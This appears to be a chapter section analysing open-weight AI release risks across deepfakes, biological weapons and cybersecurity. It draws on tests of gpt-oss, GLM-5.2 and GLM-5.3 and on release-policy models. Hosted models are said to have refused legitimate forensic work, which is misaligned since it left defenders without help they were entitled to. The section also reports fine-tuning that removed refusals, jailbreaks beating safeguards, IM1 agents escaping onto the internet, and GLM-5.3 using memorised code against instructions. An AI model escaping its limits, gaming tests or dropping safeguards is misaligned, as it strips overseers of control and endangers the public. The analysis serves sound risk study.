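Closed services usually filter their output, which makes sexual deepfakes harder to get, but this depends on the company wanting a filter and the filter working. People have made such images through closed services without access to the model's weights. In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread across social media, and 404 Media traced them to a group whose members were using Microsoft's hosted image generator. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, had it edit photographs of women and girls to show them in bikinis or underwear.

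A hosted tool can be more dangerous than an open model for a while, since its users need no graphics card or setup. But the company hosting it can change it for everybody, and Microsoft and xAI both restricted their tools after the outcry. On the curve, a hosted service can have a large n and a high m, but the company can lower m later, which the developer of an open model can't do.

The websites that host open models can do part of this job. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no variants there for making photorealistic pictures of minors. Civitai's rules had a gap for adults, because they banned sexual pictures of real people on its own pages but did not clearly ban models of people who hadn't consented. An uploader could therefore comply by choosing a modest sample image. Hugging Face banned content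 made without consent but seemed to act mainly on complaints, and it still hosted close to 200 such variants in December 2024.

### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

For biological weapons, there are no download counts to help measure misuse, and waiting for such data would be unwise. Suppose, hypothetically, that one user in ten million would attempt an attack, and that a model raises that person's chance of success by one percentage point. If ten million people use the model, the expected number of extra successful attacks is 0.01. There is about a 99% chance that the model causes no extra successful attack, but if such an attack would kill a million people, the expected toll is 10,000. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) likewise argues that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety.

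Developers therefore test models before releasing them. Testing an open-weight model only as released is misleading, because an attacker would train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to refuse such requests, and the model scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. Before OpenAI released the model, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the refusals away themselves, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

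The researchers imagined an attacker with real expertise and a computing budget of over a million dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it a good deal further. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without lowering its general ability. Then they trained it on biology questions while it used a web browser, because browsing had helped a lot on these tests in earlier OpenAI work. They also built exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill where the model was furthest behind human experts. They did not publish the resulting weights.

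The table compares the fine-tuned model with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 without refusals and with three open models of the time: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | What it asks for | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
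| ProtocolQA | Errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than R1 |
| Gryphon free response | Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in unpublished procedures supplied by experts | Worse | Clearly better |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, helped run four more tests. On average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1 with browsing.

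OpenAI labels a model "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It had rated o3 below that level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach High. That conclusion contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it looks, because the public never had a version of o3 without refusals. An attacker using the released o3 had to get past its safeguards on OpenAI's servers, where the company could monitor use and close the account. Wallace and colleagues treat the unrestricted version as an upper bound on what someone could get by jailbreaking o3, so a slightly less capable model may still be more useful to an attacker than anything they had before.

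The open models are a fairer baseline, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally stronger than any of them. But this comparison made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the other models, because the team had not given them the same hostile training. Without browsing, the released gpt-oss scored close to an existing open model on most of the tests. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release might add a small amount of biological capability, which seems about right for August 2025. They also warn that a series of such releases could reach a dangerous level even if no single one makes a large jump.

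### GLM-5.2, a year later

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, continued the series with the open-weight GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), judged it probably the most capable open model at that time.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on biology and cybersecurity and placed it only a few months behind the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both fields. If so, GLM-5.2 was probably better at these biology tasks than ChatGPT Agent, a closed product from July 2025 that OpenAI had treated as High and given extra safeguards. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Anyone can now download a model of about that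 ability and run it without safeguards.

SaferAI also found that neither GLM-5.2 nor the closed models refused any of the biology tasks, so the result doesn't show that GLM-5.2 was more willing to help with anything dangerous. It may only mean that the questions were too ordinary for any model to refuse. CAISI has better evidence, having found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American reference models did, although it may have resisted jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models.

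CAISI acknowledges that even that difference matters mostly for people who use GLM-5.2 through someone else's service. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI made the general point that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". A model some months behind the best one can be the riskier of the two if nothing restricts how people use its abilities.

### What a test score says about an attack

Making a biological weapon takes much more than answering questions about biology, and people disagree about how well a model's ability to answer such questions predicts whether it could help someone make one.

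SaferAI took its biology tasks from LAB-Bench, a set of questions about ordinary laboratory research. Epoch AI points out that LAB-Bench was not designed to measure dangerous abilities. In one part of it, ProtocolQA, which OpenAI also used, models must find mistakes that were deliberately added to public laboratory procedures. These may not resemble the mistakes people actually make. A real attacker could also look up the correct procedure, whereas OpenAI blocked the website that carries such procedures so that its model couldn't cheat. Blocking the site was sensible for a test of skill, but it makes the score harder to interpret as a measure of danger.

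Epoch AI rates the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the four tests SecureBio ran on gpt-oss, more highly because it focuses on practical knowledge that people gain by working with viruses in the lab. TroubleshootingBench also tests practical knowledge. OpenAI had experts with doctorates write out procedures that they had used themselves and that were not online, then gave twelve other experts the same questions as the model. The fine-tuned gpt-oss still scored below the experts on both tests of finding errors in procedures.

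All of these still measure written answers. An attacker also needs materials, equipment, manual skill and time to work unnoticed, and a model that scores well may be little help with the step where people usually fail. A trial that gave some people an AI model and others only the internet, then compared how many completed a harmless laboratory task, would be more convincing. Such trials are slow and expensive, and they tend to recruit novices, though trained biologists may be the first to get dangerous help from a model.

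These tests can also underestimate a model's risk. Wallace and colleagues list several ways in which they may have underestimated gpt-oss: their training data were small and patchy, they used simple tools, and a determined group might restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. A low score shows what one team couldn't get a model to do in the time it had. High scores are also weak evidence, for the reasons above, so a developer who wants to release a model and a critic who wants to stop it can both find support in the same results.

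Part of the dispute persists because developers leave so much out of their test reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' accounts of their biological and chemical tests with a reporting standard of 23 criteria. At least one account met 16 of them at least partly, so developers can report most of this information. But accounts of individual tests usually met far fewer. OpenAI's account of o3, for example, met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its ProtocolQA test, some of them only partly.

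Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) could not rule out that most of the models it tested belonged in its warning zone for biology, and held that any stronger claim would require a detailed analysis of how an attack might proceed.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If nobody can repair a model after release, the developer might train one that never learns the dangerous material, so that a little fine-tuning can't restore it. Earlier tamper-resistant safeguards, which were meant to survive changes to the weights, had mostly failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

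O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and filtered the training text for some of them. The filter searched for terms from a list associated with biological threats. Documents with two or more of these terms went to a classifier, which separated text about such threats from ordinary biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the main training set.

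The researchers tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless biology, not on actual weapons knowledge. They removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on this set, and about as well on everything else.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted for the whole attack, more than ten times as long as the best earlier safeguards. They also still lacked the knowledge after fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly undid the other defences. This helps a law firm or hospital that adapts an open model and doesn't think to test it again.

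The attack on this protection took 17 hours on two processors, which would cost perhaps a hundred dollars to rent. The attacker that Wallace and colleagues imagined had a budget ten thousand times larger. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands more, but they think the real obstacle is getting the text. Experts had spent over $200,000 making the set of questions and documents used in the attack, along with similar sets for other subjects, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. Nobody knows how much harder, or how much of it an attacker would need.

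The method failed when the models were given the relevant information along with the question. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well after reading the relevant abstract. So a model that never learned a fact can still use it after finding it with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the attacker could have searched too, so the model adds little. This is fair for a single fact in a single abstract, but less convincing for a stronger model that can gather scattered papers and work out how they fit together.

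They also tried circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles a model's internal processing when a forbidden subject comes up. Combined with filtering, it stopped the models from using the abstracts. But none of the defences worked against an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then gave it the text. Teaching the model false information about biological threats did not help either, and often raised the filtered models' scores.

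OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss seems to contradict the main result. The company had filtered its training data for hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. To measure the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which does about as well on general tests but was trained on the full amount of biology data. They expected o4-mini to do better on the biology questions, but it didn't. Casper and colleagues, whose group includes O'Brien, count this as a case where filtering was ineffective, and suggest that success may depend on the details.

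The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Halving is a much weaker treatment than removal, because a model trained on five documents about something instead of ten may still learn it. gpt-oss was also a far more capable model, and may have inferred some of what was missing from its training data. The second explanation would be more worrying, because it would mean that filtering could become less effective as models improve. Casper and colleagues leave open whether larger models need more extensive filtering, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text.

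Filtering is unlikely to do as much against sexual deepfakes. It protects against biological misuse to the extent that the missing text is rare and takes expertise to collect. For a deepfake, the missing data is 20 photographs of the victim, which may be on her Instagram page, and pornography, which is widely available. Casper and colleagues similarly find that, in language models, filtering works for whole scientific fields but not for simple tendencies such as toxic language.

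Even where filtering works, harm still rises with access, only more slowly. Suppose only a tenth of would-be attackers can restore what the developer removed. Then m falls to a tenth of its value, and a thousand people with access add 10 units of harm instead of 100, but the next thousand still add another 10. Filtering also makes the model less useful to honest users, because a vaccine researcher may want the virology it removed, and the blunt version of the filter discards plenty of harmless biology.

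### What outside scrutiny can still do

Outsiders can do the most good here before anyone publishes the weights. SecureBio's work on gpt-oss is one example, and outsiders test closed models too. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes four tests of biological knowledge, with expert scores for comparison, and three tests of longer tasks, such as writing code for a laboratory robot. A developer who gets a bad result at this stage can still add safeguards, filter the data and train again, or keep the weights private. This testing takes a few competent people, and giving the model to a million more would not improve it much but would give them access to the dangerous capabilities it was meant to keep from being misused.

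The same finding has much less effect after release. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the weights came out. If it had found a serious danger, Zhipu could have changed its own service and its next model, and governments could have warned hospitals and laboratories, but none of this would have changed the copies already downloaded.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) defends an open-weight release partly by arguing that the model's knowledge of chemistry is comparable to that of other open models. It also makes a better argument, that this knowledge doesn't go beyond publicly available science. The comparison alone is a weak defense because the baseline rises as open models become more capable. If testers discovered that an existing open model could help someone make a weapon, a developer planning to publish an equally capable one could cite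 the discovery as proof of low marginal risk.

Scrutiny can also help people who have no control over the model. Hawkins and colleagues read tags, descriptions and download counts without generating any images. From these they could tell the hosting sites which rule had a gap and that a small group of accounts was responsible for much of the supply. They suggest that the sites ban those accounts and ask for evidence of consent before hosting a model of a real person, which should make new variants harder to find.

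## Cybersecurity: the same access serves attackers and defenders

A model that can find a security hole in a web browser helps both a thief who wants to break in through it and the browser's maker, who wants to close it. Unlike with sexual deepfakes, wider access therefore adds both misuse and repairs. People who agree about what the models can do still disagree about whether wider access raises harm, lowers it, or raises it at first and lowers it later. Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis of software vulnerabilities suggests the last is possible.

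Defenders have to find and patch security holes in browsers, servers and operating systems before attackers exploit them. The patches go into that software, not the model, so it matters less that nobody can update old copies of an open-weight model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The further open models lag behind the best closed ones, the more time defenders with access to the closed ones have. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares two open models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. It concludes that leading open models do about as well as closed ones released four to seven months before them. The lag was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

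Part of the evidence comes from 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as exploiting a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI rated 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at all four difficulty levels. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

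AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was already behind the best when it came out.

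AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. When a model stalls, it's also hard to tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't keep a long plan going. The ranges have no defenders watching the network and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company should be harder to attack. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

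The open models were much cheaper. A full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra runs are less useful if they all stall at the same step. A fairer comparison uses tasks that both models solved every time, on which Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models elsewhere. Commey points out that the figures also exclude the attacker's labour and the work of getting access to a target.

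CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reached a similar result for GLM-5.2. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's cyber abilities level with those of Opus 4.6. One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable version of the program and the patch that fixes it, and has to write the most powerful exploit it can, meaning working code that takes advantage of the vulnerability. It earns points for reaching each stage, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the points, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

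CAISI had turned off the closed models' external filters for this test, so most of their customers could not have got the same help. GLM-5.2 had no such filters. It declined most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI added a jailbreak, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks. Attackers can apparently get help from GLM-5.2 if they leave out their motive.

Both institutes were testing GLM-5.2 after closed models had made a large jump in building exploits. In an experiment by Anthropic, Opus 4.6 turned vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The jump matters because a defender can often patch a vulnerability without building an exploit for it, but an attacker needs the exploit. A model that is good at finding vulnerabilities but bad at exploiting them therefore favours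 defenders. AISI warned that GLM-5.2's results didn't predict whether open models would make the same jump.

### The release of GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced its GLM-5.3 model on 14 August 2026 and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Zhipu had trained it for this by letting it practise in controlled environments. The company said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and would give access only to selected security partners during that time.

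Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights. They also report that Zhipu added systems to screen risky requests and monitor what the model is doing, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training is part of the weights that people download.

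After the two weeks, Zhipu published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of exploiting security holes.

In Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5.3 was better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, slightly above the 83.8% scored by Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%, more than twice GLM-5.2's score. An outside evaluation, published by Japan's AI Safety Institute on 30 October, also found that the model's ability to develop exploits had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).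 CAISI had already described GLM-5.3 in September as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Anthropic published the most alarming assessment on 29 September. Its central result, given in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), is that the model GLM-5.3 built a working browser exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference small enough to be chance. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and restricted it to selected defenders because of this ability. Less than five months later, anyone with the hardware could download a model that did about as well on the same test. That lag was at the short end of AISI's range, even after the jump.

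Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, they report that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They conclude that the release significantly increased what malicious people can do, though they add that defenders can use the model too.

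Anthropic competes with Zhipu and markets restricted access as the responsible alternative, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the exploit results fit what the other testers found. The safeguard figures are less important than they look, because a skilled attacker with the weights could have removed even very good refusal training.

A browser exploit is only one step in an attack on a company. The security firm Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out the rest, using 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, but never completed the other ten. In those three, it moved from one compromised application to internal services, coordinated work on several machines, and repaired its own tools when they failed. Irregular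 had not seen an open-weight model do better.

Irregular also found a reason to distrust some of GLM-5.3's scores for finding vulnerabilities. It had planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code memorised from training had helped the model. A model that has memorised the original program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. That wouldn't work on a real, undiscovered flaw, because the memorised version contains it too. GLM-5.3 also kept reproducing memorised code in tests that expressly prohibited it. This failure to follow instructions matters to a company that wants to use the model for defence, because the company would be giving it access to its own network.

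### What a lack of reported attacks can show

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter *Interconnects*, replied to Anthropic on 6 October. By Blanco's account, he pointed out that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month and that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, which he thought weakened the case for banning open models. Lambert had earlier argued, according to 4o4-ai's *claude mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*, that critics assume downloading the weights is enough, when using a model effectively also takes computing power and tools. This may help explain the lack of attacks.

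How reassuring this is depends on how likely people are to trace an attack to the model behind it. Suppose criminals used GLM-5.3 in ten serious attacks during those weeks. If each attack had a 50% chance of becoming public and being traced to the model, the chance of hearing about none of them would be about 0.1%. If each had only a 5% chance, the chance of hearing about none would be about 60%. Lambert's observation would therefore be strong evidence that the attacks hadn't happened at 50%, but very weak evidence at 5%.

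The true chance is probably low. Anthropic could report on criminals and spies who used Claude for hacking because it can monitor the service they used. Nobody can monitor GLM-5.3 on an attacker's own machines, and the commands a victim sees don't usually identify the model that wrote them. Five or six weeks is also a short time, because attackers need to set up the model and choose targets, and companies often discover a break-in long after it began.

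Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most cybercrime isn't limited by any single difficult task, and that criminals would gain most from a private assistant that helps with many ordinary tasks. If so, an open model would lead to somewhat more fraud and extortion of the usual kind. Even if total harm rose a good deal, there might be no spectacular attack to attribute.

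Lambert's observation does count against predictions of an immediate and obvious disaster. If GLM-5.3 had let thousands of amateurs shut down hospitals, people would have noticed even without knowing which model was responsible. The reports on GLM-5.3 by Irregular and the Japanese institute at the end of October still concerned simulated attacks. To detect a smaller effect, someone would have to compare the number of break-ins before and after the release and allow for everything else that changed, including the release of other models.

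### What defenders have gained

Anthropic's Project Glasswing was an attempt to help defenders find and patch vulnerabilities before a model similar to Claude Mythos Preview became widely available. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the project's members, along with more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic gave the members $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

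Fasano and colleagues say that Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, which shows that a few selected defenders can find a great many. It is much harder to find out how many of these vulnerabilities have been patched. Any that were still unpatched when GLM-5.3 came out may have become easier to attack.

Zhipu reports that its own partners had similar success. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), they used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Of these, 1,097 were of medium or high severity, and some were about 40 years old. If the maintainers learned of the vulnerabilities only when Zhipu announced the model, they had two weeks to address them before Zhipu released the weights.

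It would help to know how many of these vulnerabilities were also among Glasswing's 10,000 because, by Rescorla's reasoning, patching prevents more attacks when different searchers often find the same vulnerabilities.

In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks vulnerabilities found with AI, ranks them, and passes them to defenders of government and critical infrastructure. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone fixes the vulnerabilities.

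### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In the same month, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of the systems that run its website. The agent came from OpenAI. According to Commey's account, OpenAI's investigation found that an internal research model called IM1 was mainly responsible. OpenAI had been testing its agents' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and the agents had worked together and reached the internet without permission. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now* adds that the models had first hacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and that the episode lasted many weeks.

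Hugging Face's staff had records of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. They wanted AI agents to use these records to reconstruct the attack and identify which passwords and keys the attacker had obtained. They first tried leading models through commercial services, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands and the safeguards treated the analysis as an attempted attack. The staff then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines. This also kept the evidence away from other companies.

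The case is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can obstruct defenders when they need to act quickly. But nobody ran a controlled comparison of several hosted and self-hosted models on the same records. Hugging Face didn't name the services that refused, so it's unclear whether another would have accepted the work or how quickly a provider could have granted an exemption. It's also unclear how much longer the investigation would have taken without GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing open models, which gives it a reason to publicize the case but doesn't necessarily make its account inaccurate.

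The defenders needed a model on their own machines, but a developer could have supplied one without publishing the weights. They needed it to read records, and GLM-5.2 was good enough for that, although it was far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits. The incident is therefore a better argument for having a fairly capable open model available than for publishing GLM-5.3 as well.

Hugging Face recommended that providers keep their safeguards and that defenders have a self-hosted model tested and ready for work that hosted models reject. The intrusion also shows that keeping a model private doesn't prevent all the harm it can do, since no outsider had access to IM1.

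### Who has to wait when a developer withholds a model

Some people think restricting capable models is futile. Tom Uren argues in Lawfare that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk, and focus on securing systems instead. Defenders may not need the best models. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and that the security company Aisle says its own tools have beaten Mythos in several tests.

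In Commey's mathematical model, withholding an AI model delays only people who have no substitute. A government agency or a criminal organisation may be able to steal the weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, buy access through an intermediary, or use a foreign model. A small hospital's security staff can do little except wait for someone to publish a comparable model, so withholding one may delay the hospital more than the criminals.

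In the model, sophisticated adversaries obtain an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ_S per year and defenders at λ_D, so each group's average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's illustrative values are λ_S = 0.95 and λ_D = 0.70, which give average waits of about 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders.

Access now is worth more than access later, so Commey discounts future access at a rate ρ. While the developer withholds the model, a group's total discounted access is

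λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)].

Expected discounted access rises with λ, so adversaries get more access than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. With ρ = 0.35, adversaries can expect 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders 1.90. If the developer published the weights at once, both would get 2.86. Withholding the weights therefore delays both groups, reducing adversaries' expected access by about 0.77 discounted years and defenders' by about 0.95.

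The comparison can easily go the other way. Suppose a government wants to know how much a release would add to each group's capability after one year. The chance that a group would still have no substitute for the model by then is e^(−λ), and a release removes the need for one. If the model is equally useful to every group, e^(−λ) is also the expected capability that the release adds.

Commey gives an example in which adversaries obtain a substitute at a rate of λ_S = 0.2 per year and defenders at λ_D = 1.5, so adversaries wait five years on average and defenders eight months. Without a release, adversaries have an 18% chance of getting a substitute within the year, and defenders have a 78% chance. A release gives both groups access with certainty, which raises the adversaries' chance by 82 percentage points (e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.819) and the defenders' by 22 (e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.223). Adversaries gain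 about 3.7 times as much because defenders would probably have found a substitute anyway.

Adversaries can also gain more than defenders from a release when they are the faster group. In another of Commey's examples, the adversaries' rate is 2 and the defenders' is 0.5, but the AI model is five times as useful to the adversaries. Adversaries gain 0.677 from the release and defenders gain 0.607.

Opportunistic attackers are a separate group in the model. They lack the skill or money to find substitutes, so a public release gives them nearly the full capability. The argument that serious attackers will get the technology anyway may hold for spies and organised crime, but it doesn't address the worry about a teenager with a grudge. Safeguards that an expert could remove may still stop many opportunistic attackers.

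### When a head start is too short

Glasswing and Zhipu's two-week delay both gave selected defenders access first. Commey calculates how often defenders would deploy their protection in time, before both the public release and the adversaries' first substitute. Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish, so that they take 1/μ years on average, and let τ be the length of the head start in years. The probability of success is

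[μ / (μ + λ_S)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)].

The first factor is the chance that, if the head start never ended, defenders would finish before adversaries found a substitute. The second factor reduces that chance because the head start does end.

In Commey's example, μ = 0.5, λ_S = 4 and τ = 1, so defenders take two years on average to deploy their protection, adversaries take three months on average to find a substitute, and the head start lasts one year. The first factor is 0.5/4.5, or about 0.111, and the second is 1 − e^(−4.5), or about 0.989, so the head start succeeds with probability 0.11. Extending it would barely help, because the probability can't exceed 0.111 however long the developer waits. Faster patching would help far more, raising the probability to about 0.5 if defenders also took three months on average.

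Commey's main set of illustrative values is more favourable to defenders, who take just under five months on average (μ = 2.5), while adversaries take a little over a year (λ_S = 0.95). Even so, defenders would finish deployment within a two-week head start like Zhipu's only about 9% of the time. Two weeks may be enough to test a model and improve its safeguards, but few organisations can find, patch and update everything in that time. Glasswing's members had nearly five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, about the average deployment time under these values.

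### Four policies and six missing numbers

Commey compares four policies using a fuller version of the model, which adds the benefits of access, the harm done by opportunistic attackers, and the permanent risk from released weights, which nobody can withdraw. The table shows how often each policy was best across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and the conditions that favour it.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best | Conditions that favour it |
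|---|---|---|
| Open weights with default safeguards | 43.6% | Moderate misuse, and adversaries who find substitutes quickly |
| Selected defenders first, then open weights | 31.3% | More misuse, but large benefits from eventually giving all defenders access |
| Controlled access only | 18.3% | Severe misuse, and adversaries who find substitutes slowly |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | So little misuse that safeguards mostly get in the way of honest users |

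The percentages depend on the ranges of values Commey tried, so the 44% in the first row is not the probability that safeguarded open weights are the right choice. Controlled access is best in only 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges, but in 32.3% with wider ones, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. The table does show that none of the four policies is always wrong.

Other assumptions in the model also affect the ranking. Commey's starting values give the open policies larger general benefits, such as privacy and competition, than controlled access, and Commey calls this ordering the paper's most consequential structural assumption. The model also treats attackers' and defenders' searches for substitutes as independent. In practice, both may get the same substitute on the same day, as happened when Zhipu published GLM-5.3. After that, withholding a comparable AI model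 gives neither group much of a lead in access, although the group that puts GLM-5.3 to use faster still has an advantage.

Commey doesn't claim to know which row describes the real world, and lists six quantities that nobody has measured:

1. How long sophisticated adversaries take to get an adequate substitute by any route.
2. How long different kinds of defenders take to get one that they can legally use, and what it costs them.
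3. How long defenders take to turn access into protection that they have tested and installed.
4. How many attackers would be able to act only because of a public release, and how much harm they would do.
5. How much defensive work wider participation adds, and whether it is cheaper to turn the same capability into an attack or into protection.
6. How often hosted models block legitimate defensive work, how long an exemption takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems.

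AISI's figure of four to seven months is the gap between two release dates, so it can't be used as the adversaries' waiting time. A criminal group may take much longer to make good use of an open model, and a spy agency may already have stolen a better one. The time from access to protection should be the easiest of these quantities to measure, because Glasswing's members presumably have records of when they found each vulnerability, when they finished the patch and how many machines have installed it. They could publish the totals without revealing where the remaining vulnerabilities are.

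## Matching the release decision to the shape of the risk

A developer may want researchers to check its model for bias without letting anyone use it to make a weapon. Publishing the weights can't achieve this, because anyone who downloads them to study hiring decisions also gets whatever the model has learned about viruses and network intrusion, and can fine-tune any of it. Publishing weights therefore changes the model's other risks along with the risk of bias.

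### Loosening the bundle

The bundling applies to weights, but a developer can give other kinds of access to the people who need them. Buolamwini and Gebru measured the bias of face-analysis services as ordinary customers, and Thiel found abuse images in LAION-5B by checking a list of links. A developer that keeps its weights private because of biological risks could still sell queries to anyone, let testers write the opening words of the model's response (some of the best black-box tools require this), and show auditors its training data. Repairs are harder for outsiders to make without the weights. Perplexity needed R1's weights to remove the model's censorship because DeepSeek was unlikely to do so itself.

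Developers may also be able to keep some dangerous abilities out of the weights they publish. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, with the limits described earlier. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes attempts to train selected abilities into separate modules, which the developer can leave out of the published file. So far researchers have shown this only at small scale. If it worked for large models, a developer could publish the main model and give only vetted laboratories access to a virology module. Separate modules would probably help less with hacking, since a model that is good at debugging code already has much of what it needs to find vulnerabilities.

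### What each shape recommends

If only one harm mattered, the release decision would be fairly clear. If that harm falls as access widens, as it may with bias, the developer should publish the weights, provided that somebody fixes the flaws and users install the fixes. If the harm rises with every increase in access, as with sexual deepfakes and probably biological weapons, the developer should withhold the weights or remove the model's ability to cause that harm before publishing them.

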